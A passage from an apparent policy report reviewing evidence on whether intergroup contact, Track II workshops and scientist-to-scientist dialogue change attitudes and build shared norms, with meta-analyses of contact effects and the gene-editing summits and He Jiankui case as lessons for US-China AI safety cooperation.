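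The 2024 study was a stronger test because it was a pre-registered experiment, in which the researchers publicly fixed the main outcomes before analysing the results. They randomly assigned 138 applicants, mostly aged 10 to 13, to the league or a waiting list. Players trained weekly with their own group and met the other group for five to eight joint practices over the season. About seven months after assignment, Asimovic and colleagues found no clear effect on attitudes toward the other group or on willingness to stand up to peers. The sample was small enough that they could have missed a modest effect, and coaches and teachers had also let nine children from the waiting list join.

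The league is meant to work over several years, so the researchers combined the experiment with surveys of 645 other players, some of whom had taken part for three years. Their estimates suggest that longer participation helped Jewish boys in particular, who reported defending the other side's perspective more often in conversation. Even after three years, there was no clear effect on willingness to censure a peer's aggression. The estimates depend on the surveyed players resembling those in the experiment in every way the researchers could not measure. All the answers are the players' own accounts of what they do or would do, because the researchers could not watch them among their friends.

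### Kelman's workshops and the Oslo accords

Kelman worked with people much closer to power. From the 1970s he and his colleagues brought Israelis and Palestinians together for confidential meetings he called problem-solving workshops. A typical workshop has four to eight participants from each side, and social scientists lead the discussion.

The organisers looked for people who could spread ideas afterwards, such as former officials, senior journalists and heads of think tanks. In the workshops, each side explained what its society needed and feared, and what its leaders could not concede without losing support. The participants then looked for solutions that both societies might accept. Kelman wanted them to trust one another, but mainly so that they could do this work. They were then supposed to take the ideas to political leaders and the public through private advice, articles and speeches.

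Nadim Rouhana, a psychologist who ran some of the workshops with Kelman, examines the method critically in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*. Their continuing series of workshops brought members of the Israeli parliament and a former ambassador together with a representative of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Before the peace process, Israeli law forbade Israelis to meet PLO representatives, and the government refused to negotiate with the PLO. Israel and the PLO signed the first of the Oslo accords in September 1993, after secret talks in Norway.

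Kelman argued that his workshops had contributed to Oslo by preparing people who could negotiate productively, supplying information and ideas for the negotiations, and helping to create a political atmosphere in which a new relationship was possible. Rouhana sees no clear empirical evidence for any of these claims. He gives more weight to the continuing confrontation with the Palestinians, the PLO's weakness after the 1991 Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, all of which gave the Israeli government strategic reasons to negotiate.

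He does think that unofficial contact may have made the decision easier. Many organisations had held hundreds of meetings between Israelis and Palestinians, and people on the Israeli left and in the Labor Party had come home with a new view of the other side. Once the government saw an advantage in talking to the PLO, it could draw on their support. This account is believable and resembles the seismic project in Kazakhstan, where scientists helped a leader do something he already wanted to do. But it credits all of these meetings together, and it would be very hard to work out what Kelman's small part added. Even if he was right about Oslo, the workshops did not help create a durable norm, because the peace process collapsed into violence in 2000.

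### The re-entry problem

Kelman's method depends on participants remembering what they learned and talking about it at home. Rouhana doubts that either happens reliably. In the continuing workshops, he noticed that participants could not always apply what they had learned in earlier meetings to new events, especially when relations outside the workshops had worsened. At home they heard only their own side's explanation of each incident. He calls this "unlearning", and says participants often had to learn the same things again when they next met.

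Participants who do remember may keep quiet, because someone who explains an enemy's fears risks being called a traitor or losing influence. Many therefore soften what they learned until their colleagues can accept it, and by then it may have lost much of its force. More frequent meetings could help participants remember, but they might also make it harder to speak openly if colleagues grow suspicious of someone who keeps travelling to see the enemy.

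Other studies also suggest that changes fade, though by differing amounts. Schroeder and Risen mention three unpublished dissertations on Middle East programmes in which attitudes improved, then returned to their starting point within two months. Kanol (2014), in *Social Cohesion Activities and Attitude Change in Cyprus*, surveyed 55 participants at camps that brought the island's two communities together and followed 14 of them for up to 25 months. Those 14 can illustrate how people felt later, but are too few to give a useful estimate of how much of the change lasted.

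A study that Rouhana describes gives less reason to hope that norms will survive a crisis. Bargal and Bar compared Arab and Jewish high school students in Israel who attended workshops with other students in each year from 1984 to 1988. The participants' attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others. Bargal and Bar concluded that political events might explain these changes better than the workshops did, though they also thought their questionnaires missed part of what participants had gained.

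Organisers have tried to make the return easier. A guide by Kaufman, who trains people to run such workshops, sets aside the final phase for planning it. Seeds of Peace keeps former campers in touch through newsletters and events. Inviting two or three people from the same institution might also help, since each would have a colleague who had heard the same arguments.

### Influence and freedom

The people best placed to carry an idea to a government are often the least free to consider it. A serving official has a position to defend, and the other side may treat a passing remark as a concession. A retired professor can discuss ideas more freely, but ministers have less reason to listen to him.

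Kelman and Cohen recognised in *The Problem-Solving Workshop* in the 1970s that a workshop has to change its participants and also get that change into policy, and that arrangements that help with one can hinder the other. Kelman's answer was to invite people who, according to a description of his method in the Weatherhead Center's *The Transformation of Intractable Conflicts*, were influential but not directly involved in policymaking, and "therefore more flexible".

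This compromise probably has some of both drawbacks, since such people can still lose their standing at home and must still persuade somebody else to act. Among the nuclear scientists, Topchiev had been close to power and Rotblat independent of it, while Hecker moved from the first position to the second when he left Los Alamos for Stanford. The chief scientist of an AI company is in a slightly different position, because he may be able to change the company's testing himself, but he also has commercial secrets to protect.

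### Why so little is known about Track II

*Interactive Conflict Resolution*, by Saunders, Diamond and colleagues, makes the practitioners' case in the same volume as Rouhana's critique. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, writes that the field has "a significant track record". Rouhana replies that, as practised, it has not demonstrably contributed to resolving conflicts. Both had long experience of such meetings, but they could disagree this much because there were so few good evaluations.

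According to Rouhana, workshops are hard to evaluate partly because organisers seldom say what they expect to change. Many promise only to contribute to peace, which no evaluator can check. Even some precise goals are very hard to measure. If a minister adopts an idea five years after a workshop, he may have got it from a participant, a newspaper or his own staff.

Experiments are also difficult. There are few senior people to assign at random, and many would resent being research subjects. Questionnaires before and after a meeting can make the discussion feel artificial and endanger its confidentiality. Experiments can raise ethical objections too, for example if researchers have to hide a study's purpose from its participants.

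That leaves evaluators relying on organisers and participants, who have reasons to overrate what they did. Organisers need to justify their funding, and many have built careers on the method. Participants may want to believe they spent their time well. Rouhana adds that organisers from abroad see the conflict mainly through the workshop, so they can easily mistake trust between a dozen people for trust between two nations. Participants are less likely to make this mistake because they go home to the conflict.

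None of this means that the meetings fail, but Rouhana also rejects the common assumption that any meeting is better than none. He mentions critics who claimed that a workshop in Northern Ireland had the opposite of its intended effect. To learn more, he suggests that researchers interview participants several times after a workshop, compare their speeches and articles with what they learned there, and ask outsiders whether they find the workshop's ideas acceptable. Funders could probably pay for all this with a small fraction of what the meetings cost.

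### Students who cross borders

Study abroad involves far more people than Track II and gives them months in the other country. In 2014 the political scientist Calvert Jones tested the old idea that such contact creates a sense of international community. Jones compared American students who had returned from studying abroad with others about to leave. Both groups had chosen to go, so self-selection explains much less of the difference between them than it would if the comparison were with students who stayed at home.

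The returning students felt no stronger sense of shared community with the country they had visited, but they saw it as less threatening. The reduced sense of threat may matter more for safety norms. The Americans and Soviets accepted limits on missile defences without feeling any kinship, but states are unlikely to accept a limit if each expects the other to exploit it. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to rivals, because most American students who go abroad choose friendly countries.

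Fan, Pan, Shao and Xu found that the way hosts treat Chinese students in the United States affects the students' political views. In a survey experiment, students who read racist comments about Chinese people expressed more support for authoritarian rule in China. Criticism of the Chinese government without racism did not have this effect, so the discrimination seems to have pushed students toward their government.

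The researchers measured the reaction soon after the students read the comments, so it may not have lasted. A student who meets discrimination repeatedly over several years could be affected more deeply or get used to it. The finding suggests that one argument for exchanges is too simple, because a Chinese student in America may learn how American laboratories work but also that some Americans despise him. Officials who treat Chinese scientists as suspects because of their origin, as many believe happened to Wen Ho Lee, might provoke a similar reaction, though the experiment did not test this.

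### Whether teenagers can tell us about senior scientists

A funder could reasonably object to using these numbers, because 15-year-olds at summer camp are so different from 60-year-old computer scientists. Young people's opinions are probably easier to change, so a dialogue among senior scientists may not achieve half a standard deviation in three weeks. But American and Chinese AI researchers may also have little prejudice to lose. Many of the campers had personally experienced violence in the conflict, while the researchers have no such history, and many of them read the same papers and admire each other's work. If so, a funder could learn very little from a small change in attitudes about whether a meeting had succeeded.

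The objection is weaker for re-entry. Kelman's participants were experienced adults who had thought about the conflict for years, and they still unlearned some of what they had heard after returning home. Scientists do have one advantage, because a technical argument can be written down and colleagues at home can check it without trusting whoever brought it back. The Soviet scientists who came to accept the case against missile defence could show others the reasoning, but they would have found it much harder to pass on a new impression of what the Americans intended.

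One participant can also matter more in a dialogue between senior scientists than in a youth camp. An average across 279 teenagers is a sensible measure of a camp because no camper has much more power than another. In a dialogue of 20 scientists, the average could stay the same even if one person who advises a head of government changed his mind. Schroeder and Risen make the related argument that their results show lasting change is possible for some people, whatever the average. But this reasoning also makes failure easy to excuse, because an organiser can always say that the one conversation that mattered has not yet had its effect.

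## 2006 to 2026: What the meta-analyses of contact found

Results from the camps, workshops and sports leagues varied from a fairly large improvement in Maine to no clear effect in Israel. A single study's result can be misleading, by chance or because its participants were unusual. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the average effect and how much it varies between them. In four meta-analyses since 2006, the average effect of contact on prejudice ranged from 0.43σ, a moderate change, to 0.08σ, which is too small for anyone at a meeting to notice.

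### How researchers combine the studies

Researchers express each study's result as the difference, in standard deviations (σ), between people who had contact and people who did not. They then average the results, giving more weight to precise studies. Suppose a small study finds an effect of 0.5σ with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.25σ, and a large study finds 0.05σ with a standard error of 0.05σ. Each result's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, so the weights are 16 and 400, and the average is about 0.07σ.

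That calculation assumes that both studies measured the same underlying effect. Contact probably works better in some places than in others, so most researchers add the variance of the true effects to each squared standard error before weighting the studies. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1σ, the weights become about 14 and 80, and the average rises to about 0.12σ. Small studies therefore keep considerable influence, which is a problem if chance inflated the results of the ones that were published.

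A study with 50 people in each group normally reaches statistical significance only if the measured effect is at least 0.39σ. If contact really had an effect of 0.08σ, most such studies would produce no significant result, and researchers might never write them up, a problem called publication bias. The few that did reach significance would overstate the effect by a factor of about five or more. Researchers can make this distortion worse by trying several outcomes or methods of analysis and reporting whichever gives a significant result, which is called p-hacking. Pre-registration makes both problems easier to detect, because anyone can look up which experiments researchers planned and what they meant to measure.

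### From 0.43σ to 0.08σ

In *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies with more than 250,000 participants in 38 countries. Contact was typically associated with less prejudice, by 0.43 standard deviations on average, and it seemed to improve opinions of whole groups as well as of the people met. Allport's conditions made the effect larger but were not essential. More rigorous studies found larger effects, and Pettigrew and Tropp found no sign that self-selection or publication bias explained the result. Many psychologists considered it settled that contact reduces prejudice.

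In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) pointed out that only 5 percent of those studies were experiments. Another 71 percent were surveys, which can't easily separate the effect of contact from self-selection. The rest compared people in a programme with others outside it, without assigning anyone at random.

Paluck and colleagues then looked for every study that had assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later, and found 27. The average effect, 0.39σ, was almost the same as before, but larger studies tended to find smaller effects. A line fitted through the results predicted an effect of about zero for an infinitely large study, though with a very wide margin of error. The three studies with analysis plans published in advance averaged only 0.016σ, compared with 0.45σ for the others. Three studies are too few for a firm conclusion,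 but the difference was worrying. None of the 27 studies tested contact across racial or ethnic lines among people over 25.

By the 2020s there were enough pre-registered experiments to analyse separately. For *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025), the economist Matt Lowe searched three public registries and found 53 suitable experiments. Lowe could find results for 41 of them, which had 39,623 participants in 23 countries. He counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as the main ones. In about half of the experiments the average participant was over 25.

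Contact alone reduced prejudice by an average of 0.08σ in experiments that changed only whom people met, for example by putting some players in mixed sports teams and others in teams from one group. The average was 0.13σ in experiments that compared people who got contact plus something else, such as job training, with people who got nothing. Larger experiments did not clearly tend to find smaller effects, which suggests that Lowe's method removed much of the bias. But if the 12 experiments without results found smaller effects than the others, the true averages would be lower.

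The newest estimate is much higher. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, combined 209 outcomes from 61 papers and found an average of 0.29σ.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, few with random assignment | 0.43σ |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomised studies with delayed measurement | 0.39σ |
| Lowe, contact alone | 25 pre-registered experiments | 0.08σ |
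| Lowe, contact with other activities | 22 pre-registered experiments | 0.13σ |
| Clochard, all papers | 61 papers on randomised contact | 0.29σ |
| Clochard, registered studies only | fewer than 40 percent of the 61 papers | 0.15σ |

Most of the difference between the last two comes from which studies and outcomes they include. Clochard searched the academic literature back to 1972, and most of the papers were not pre-registered. With pre-registered studies alone, Clochard's average falls to 0.15σ, close to Lowe's figure for contact combined with other activities. Clochard also pools those programmes with experiments on contact alone, and uses the main outcomes each paper reports, whereas Lowe uses the outcomes in the original plan. The choice of outcomes can make a large difference. For 13 studies that both covered, Lowe's average was 0.04σ, while an earlier version of Clochard's analysis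 had 0.12σ. Online experiments can't explain the gap, because only Lowe includes them and they raise the average.

Clochard found signs of both publication bias and p-hacking. One statistical correction reduced the average effect to 0.24σ and another to 0.17σ. Both figures are clearly above zero, so Clochard concludes that contact works. That seems right, and Lowe would agree that the average effect is positive. But someone deciding whether to pay for a new programme needs an estimate that includes disappointing results, and registered studies are much more likely to report those, so the best guess is around 0.1σ.

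### Allport's conditions

These averages may include badly designed programmes, so Lowe looked separately at 14 in-person experiments on contact alone that met all four of Allport's conditions. Their average effect was slightly smaller than the average for all 25. Among those that also provided at least four hours of contact, it was about 0.05σ.

Two experiments in Norwegian army barracks came very close to Allport's ideal. Recruits of equal rank were randomly assigned to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, where they trained together and answered to the same officers. Finseraas and Kotsadam found that living with recruits from ethnic minorities improved soldiers' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but did not make them more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth found that men who shared a room with women came to hold more egalitarian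 views, but the difference had disappeared six months after the camp. Scientists from rival states would have far less time together and would then return to different authorities.

The conditions may still help, because experiments that meet all four differ from the rest in many other ways, such as who took part and what the researchers measured. Varying one condition within the same experiment is more informative, and the few researchers who have done so mostly found that the condition helped.

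Lowe had earlier done this with cricket in India, assigning men from different castes to play on the same team or on opposing ones. Men who had teammates from other castes behaved in a friendlier way toward other castes. Playing against them seemed to have a negative effect, although the estimate was imprecise. It made little difference whether players were paid for their team's performance or their own, so a common goal may still help when teammates compete to some degree. But AI researchers in the United States and China spend most of their working lives on opposing teams, and a dialogue gives them a shared task only briefly.

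Arkadev Ghosh studied Hindu and Muslim workers in a factory in West Bengal. Some tasks required continuous coordination, as on an assembly line, while others let people work more independently. Mixing Hindus and Muslims on a team slowed production only on the tasks that required continuous coordination, and those were also the only tasks on which it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims. If the same holds for scientists, it is a reason to prefer joint research to conversation, because people who run an experiment together have to resolve their misunderstandings to make progress.

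Equal status seems to affect how long the effect of contact lasts. Kenneth Greene and colleagues paired supporters of opposing political parties in Mexico for a ten-minute online task. They told some pairs that both people's answers would count toward the reward, and others that only one person's would. Both kinds of contact made people more tolerant at first, but only the effect of equal contact persisted three weeks later. An organiser could easily apply this by letting both sides set the agenda and draft the statement, much as Pugwash gave each country the same number of seats on its committee. But this is only one experiment, and it followed people for only three weeks.

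In nearly all the papers, the researchers claim to have met at least one of the conditions, so Clochard asked people online to read descriptions of the experiments and rate how well each met them. The average ratings were roughly 60 to 70 out of 100, and no paper fully met any condition. Studies that scored higher on common goals found smaller effects. Clochard warns that this is only a correlation, and the cricket experiment is better evidence about common goals. But the ratings suggest that "meets all four conditions" often describes what the researchers intended better than what the participants experienced.

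The content of a conversation may matter more than contact itself. In Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers door to door for conversations of about ten minutes on either transgender people or recycling. The first conversation asked residents to consider transgender people's perspective, and it increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4σ. Only some of the canvassers were transgender, so Lowe could estimate the effect of contact separately. Contact increased tolerance by about 0.1σ at the first follow-up and had no detectable effect after that. Later experiments found effects of conversation about half as large, which is still more than contact usually achieves. For a dialogue on AI, this suggests spending the time on a specific disagreement, such as which test result should stop a release, and relying less on dinners and excursions to change minds.

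### Generalisation

Lowe's results contradict the earlier finding that contact changes opinions about whole groups as easily as opinions about individuals. In experiments that measured both, the effect on attitudes and behaviour toward the group was 0.14 to 0.20σ smaller than the effect on outcomes that included the people participants had met. This evidence comes from only about a dozen comparisons, but the same pattern appeared at the camp in Maine.

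In an experiment in Iraq, Salma Mousa assigned Christian football players from communities recently displaced by Islamic State either to all-Christian teams or to teams with Muslim players. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. They were no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, attend a mixed social event or donate to a mixed charity. The players seem to have formed friendships without changing how they behaved toward Muslims elsewhere.

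A friendship between scientists may be useful even if their trust doesn't extend to anyone else. Hecker and Hu kept talking after their governments stopped cooperating, and Mousa's players had roughly this kind of lasting connection. But safety norms have to cover people who have never met. An American engineer who trusts one researcher at Zhipu also needs some reason to think that the rest of the company and its competitors will hold back a dangerous model.

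One obstacle is that people can treat a likeable individual as an exception. Psychologists disagree about how to prevent this. Some recommend playing down group identities so that people meet as individuals. Others think participants should stay aware of the groups and see the person they meet as typical, because otherwise they have no reason to apply what they learn to anyone else. The second view is a problem for the old claim that scientists can set aside their nationality. If a Chinese researcher seems exceptionally cosmopolitan, Western colleagues may learn very little from the friendship about Chinese laboratories in general.

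In an experiment in India by Anujit Chakraborty and colleagues, Hindus worked for six days with either the same Muslim partner or a different one each day. Those with a single partner formed stronger social and economic ties, but only those with several partners changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither group changed its behaviour toward Muslims in general. An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore have to choose between inviting the same people back, which builds trust between them, and inviting new people, which may help both sides learn more about each other.

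### Online meetings

Online contact had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than contact in person. In one American experiment, Democrats and Republicans chatted by text about the 2020 election with someone from the other party. Three days later, their hostility toward that party was 0.36 standard deviations lower than that of people who had worked alone, writing an essay about the election.

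Lowe suggests that people may feel less anxious online, pay closer attention to the task, or guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is easy to do in an online survey. There were only seven such experiments, and six were about political parties, so the difference may also reflect the groups involved. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to meet online or in person, so the result is a good reason to try online meetings between scientists, who often can't get visas, but not to expect them to work better than meeting in person.

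### When contact makes things worse

Lowe estimates that about one in four future programmes would have a negative effect, even if they met all of Allport's conditions. The average effect is 0.08σ, and programmes' true effects vary around it with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1σ. If they follow a bell curve, about a fifth fall below zero, and uncertainty about the average and the spread raises the figure to about a quarter. Most of these negative effects would be small. Lowe expects 95 percent of future programmes to have effects between about −0.2σ and 0.35σ.

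Clochard describes backlash as rare because only 8 of the 209 outcomes were significantly negative. This is compatible with Lowe's finding. A programme that increased prejudice by 0.05σ would count toward Lowe's quarter but would almost never produce a statistically significant result.

In Lebanon, Mousa and colleagues put Lebanese and Syrian adolescents into mixed or separate classes for 12 weeks of psychological and social support. Afterwards, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely than those from separate classes to attend an event about the other group's culture. A questionnaire alone would therefore have made the programme look successful. The Lebanese, the dominant group, accounted for the drop in attendance. The researchers suggest that these students may have had enough of each other's company.

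The results also depend on the comparison group. In Nigeria, Scacco and Warren gave Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer training in mixed or single-religion classes. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination relative to men who got no training. Meetings that bring together scientists from only one side could conceivably have a similar effect. This doesn't seem to be a general rule, however, since Lowe found no clear harm from contact within one's own group across five experiments.

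### Following the same people over time

Experiments usually create contact that would not otherwise have happened. To study ordinary contact, psychologists survey the same people several times and check whether those who report more contact in one survey have better attitudes in the next, after allowing for the attitudes they already had. For years, results from these surveys supported the contact hypothesis.

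Some people are persistently more open to outsiders than others. They will have more contact and better attitudes in every survey, and the usual method can mistake this for an effect of contact. To see how much difference this makes, Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 31 datasets covering 33,348 people in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact*. The usual method gave a small positive effect. They then tried two stricter methods. One takes fuller account of people's earlier contact and attitudes. The other compares each person with their own average, to test whether people who have more contact than usual at one time have better attitudes than usual later.

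On a scale close to that of a correlation, the estimated effect was about 0.05 with the usual method but only 0.02 and 0.01 with the two stricter methods, and neither of those was significant. People who generally had more contact also generally had better attitudes, with a correlation of about 0.3, but self-selection would produce that correlation even if contact changed nobody.

Friehs and colleagues, who are contact researchers themselves, don't conclude that the theory is wrong. Only about a quarter of the data sets were large enough to detect effects of the usual size, though the combined sample was much larger. Most of the people surveyed also already met the other group in their daily lives, and one more conversation with a familiar neighbour may not change much. A first encounter might have a greater effect, but these surveys would mostly have missed it.

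*Fluctuations in Prejudice Do Not Track Fluctuations in Ordinary Contact* (Shulman, Meleady and colleagues, 2024) tested another possible defence, that the surveys were too far apart to catch short-lived effects. The researchers surveyed three groups of about 1,000 white British adults five times each, at intervals of a day, a week or a month. Changes in how often people met members of ethnic minorities did not predict later changes in prejudice at any of these intervals.

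The idea that large changes in contact matter has more support. In *Contact Ruptures*, Meleady, Shulman and colleagues followed 429 British students through their first year of university and 373 people through a year of study abroad. Both groups suddenly met many more people of other nationalities. Attitudes improved most among those whose positive contact increased most, and tended to worsen among those with more negative contact. Improvement was associated with close contact but not with casual contact.

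Nobody assigned these students to their experiences at random, so a student who was becoming more open for some other reason might have sought out foreign friends. Contact and attitudes also changed over the same period, which makes it hard to say which came first. But the idea is plausible and useful for comparing forms of scientific contact. For an AI researcher who already has Chinese co-authors and sees Chinese colleagues at conferences, a three-day dialogue is a small change. A year in a Beijing laboratory would be a large one, as the first visit to Sarov in 1992 was for the Los Alamos scientists.

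### What a small effect means for a meeting of thirty people

If half of a group holds a favourable attitude, an effect of 0.08σ would raise that share to about 54 percent, because the standard deviation of the yes-or-no answer is 0.5, and 0.08 times 0.5 is 0.04. In a school system with a million pupils, that would be 40,000 more children, at very little cost if the schools only had to change the seating plan. At a dialogue for thirty scientists, it would be about one more person.

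It would also be practically impossible to detect. Suppose an evaluator compares people assigned to a dialogue with people assigned to stay at home. The number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.08² = 2,450.

The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of meeting that standard if the effect is real. The evaluator would need 2,450 people who attend dialogues and 2,450 who stay home, which means about 82 dialogues of thirty people with nobody attending twice. Surveying everyone beforehand as well would reduce this to about 1,250 in each group, if people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7. But people at the same meeting influence one another, so their answers are not independent, which raises the number needed.

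By the same formula, an evaluator comparing thirty people at a single dialogue with thirty at home could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 0.72σ, which is larger than the immediate change after three weeks at the camp in Maine. If a questionnaire finds no improvement after one dialogue, that is therefore only weak evidence that the dialogue failed. Any statistically significant improvement it finds is probably an overestimate, for the same reason that effects in small published studies tend to be overestimates.

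Funders would learn more by following outcomes that could change by a large amount and that outsiders can check, such as whether a laboratory adopts a test that its researchers discussed at a meeting. Comparing a few dozen laboratories would still be difficult, but if two thirds of those with a participant adopted the test and only a third of the others did, the difference would be about 0.7 standard deviations, and an evaluator would have a reasonable chance of detecting it. Self-selection would remain a problem unless organizers chose at random which laboratories to invite.

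### From less prejudice to a shared norm

The meta-analyses measure prejudice and relations between groups, and better relations don't reliably lead people to act. In *Does Intergroup Contact Foster Solidarity With the Disadvantaged?*, Sengupta, Reimer and colleagues followed New Zealanders of European descent for seven years. Shulman and colleagues summarise the results as showing virtually no sign that people who had more positive contact than usual with Māori then gave them more political support.

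Friendly contact might even make people less willing to complain. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies of disadvantaged groups. Members who had more contact with the advantaged group saw slightly less injustice and were slightly less inclined to take collective action. The correlations were only about −0.07, and they disappeared for positive contact once the researchers took negative contact into account. Rival scientists are also not a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one. Still, a norm depends on people objecting when someone breaks it, and it may be harder to accuse a friend's laboratory than a stranger's, as Sverdlov's remark about discounting allegations suggested.

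Norms belong to groups, so changing a few people may achieve little if their colleagues still expect the old behaviour. Experiments on whole communities are rare. In Nigeria, Christopher Grady and colleagues worked with ten communities where farmers and herders were in conflict. Mixed committees spent about $27,000 on projects such as wells, while mediators trained local leaders and villagers discussed the conflict in public forums. After 18 months, people in these communities reported better attitudes and felt safer than people in five comparison communities. Most people in the ten communities had not taken part directly, which fits the idea that visible cooperation changed what the community considered normal. But the study covered only fifteen communities, and the money and mediation may explain most of the difference.

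Discussion within one's own group can also change conduct. In Duncan Webb's study in Chennai, India, participants were 32 percent less likely to choose a transgender worker for a grocery delivery. When Webb had people first discuss the choice with two neighbours, the discrimination disappeared. Most of what the neighbours said was favourable to transgender workers, and it seems to have persuaded the others. A conversation among colleagues at home could strengthen a safety norm more than another meeting abroad, provided that somebody argues for the norm.

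The best evidence on who should make that argument comes from American schools. Elizabeth Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow (2016), in *Changing climates of conflict*, studied 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 students in total. They mapped each school's social network by asking students whom they chose to spend time with. Then they randomly selected half of the schools and, within each of these, a group of 20 to 32 students. These students met regularly during the year with a trained adult, identified common conflicts at their school and took a public stand against them, for example by putting up posters.

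Over the year, disciplinary reports of conflict between students were about 30 percent lower in these schools than in the others. The effect was larger where the group happened to include more students whom many schoolmates had named. These well-connected students also did more to spread the view that conflict was not normal at their school. Because the groups were chosen at random, this is much stronger evidence than the usual observation that popular people are influential.

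None of these students had to meet a rival group, so the experiment tests how a norm spreads within a community, not whether contact with rivals can create one. The schools also wanted less conflict, while a company may lose money by delaying a model. Even so, the results suggest inviting people whom colleagues watch and talk to, who may not be the most famous or senior. Organisers could find them by asking a laboratory's engineers whose advice they seek when they are unsure whether a model is safe. The size of the student groups is another reason to invite several people from the same institution. The groups made up roughly 5 to 7 percent of an average school and spent a year on the work, whereas a laboratory with a thousand employees may send one chief scientist to a dialogue for three days.

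## 2015 to 2026: Limits agreed by Chinese and Western biologists

Biologists in China and the West have agreed on limits to their own work since 2015. Their record is the closest comparison for AI, because it involves the same rival states, the research can do harm as well as good, and scientists wrote the limits. They agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, that biologists should follow ten principles of biosecurity, and that nobody should create bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. These agreements are easy to document, but it is harder to find out whether funders, universities and governments adopted the limits, and harder still to find anyone who kept to a limit when they would have gained by breaking it.

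### The 2015 summit on gene editing

Biologists have used CRISPR since 2012 to cut and alter genes. A child who develops from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University edited human embryos for the first time, using ones that could not have developed into babies. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that most Western scientists disapproved. Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, defended the experiment as basic research, but he too opposed using edited embryos for reproduction.

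In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. Two of the organising committee's twelve members were from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee's statement, published by the National Academies as *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), allowed laboratory research on human embryos to continue as long as nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The committee wrote that "it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. It also called for the question to be revisited regularly. The presidents of the academies welcomed the statement the same day, in the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015).

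The committee chose a limit that both sides already accepted and that still allowed Chinese laboratories to do the work Western scientists had criticised. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* points out that Chinese guidelines on assisted reproduction already prohibited altering an embryo's genes for reproduction. Neither country had to give anything up, but the summit gave them a common text that Chinese officials later drew on.

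### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui's career depended on the kind of exchange that funders like to support. The Chinese biophysicist earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and worked at Stanford before opening a laboratory in Shenzhen in 2012. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) traces how he came to know the leading figures in gene editing. In August 2016 he met Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, at a conference in New York. A few months later she invited him to a small meeting in California on the ethics of the technique. There he said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior".

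Five weeks later he applied for ethical approval to create some. His team planned to edit embryos whose fathers carried HIV, disabling a gene that the virus uses to infect cells. A routine laboratory procedure already kept the fathers from infecting their children. The first couples agreed to take part in June 2017. The following month he spoke again at the New York conference, where he urged everyone to go slowly and did not mention that his own trial had begun.

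Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what He was doing. Several of them objected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent more than half an hour telling He why the experiment was wrong and assumed he had talked him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, criticised the medical reasoning but added that he would "rather not be kept in the loop".

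William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, "spent many hours" talking with He Jiankui, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). "I felt like I was building a relationship that might preempt foolish behavior", Hurlbut told Cohen. Funders of scientific dialogue have a similar hope. But Hurlbut didn't know that the trial was already under way during most of these conversations.

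The norm against edited pregnancies clearly existed before He Jiankui broke it, since colleagues disapproved when they heard of his plans, but they had no similar norm about what to do next. Greely (2019) names several academics who had hints or direct knowledge of the experiment and said nothing. Hurlbut's explanation, that people "weren't clear what to do", seems fair. The 2015 committee had asked for an international forum to discuss clinical uses of gene editing, but had not suggested where to report such a use. An AI researcher who learns from a foreign friend that a laboratory is about to cross a red line would face the same choice and need to know beforehand whom to tell.

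In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, a journalist found He Jiankui's trial in an online registry, and He confirmed that a woman had given birth to twin girls. Chinese biologists reacted within days. Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment* translates an open letter in which 122 signatories called the experiment "crazy". Reuters' *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims* reports that two Chinese scientific societies also condemned it. The signatories risked little by denouncing a man already in disgrace, and some may have been thinking of the reputation of Chinese science. But they signed before any official investigation had reported, which suggests that many Chinese biologists held the norm themselves.

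The organisers in Hong Kong were less categorical. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they judged that the experiment had "failed to conform with international norms", but they did not call for a ban and thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

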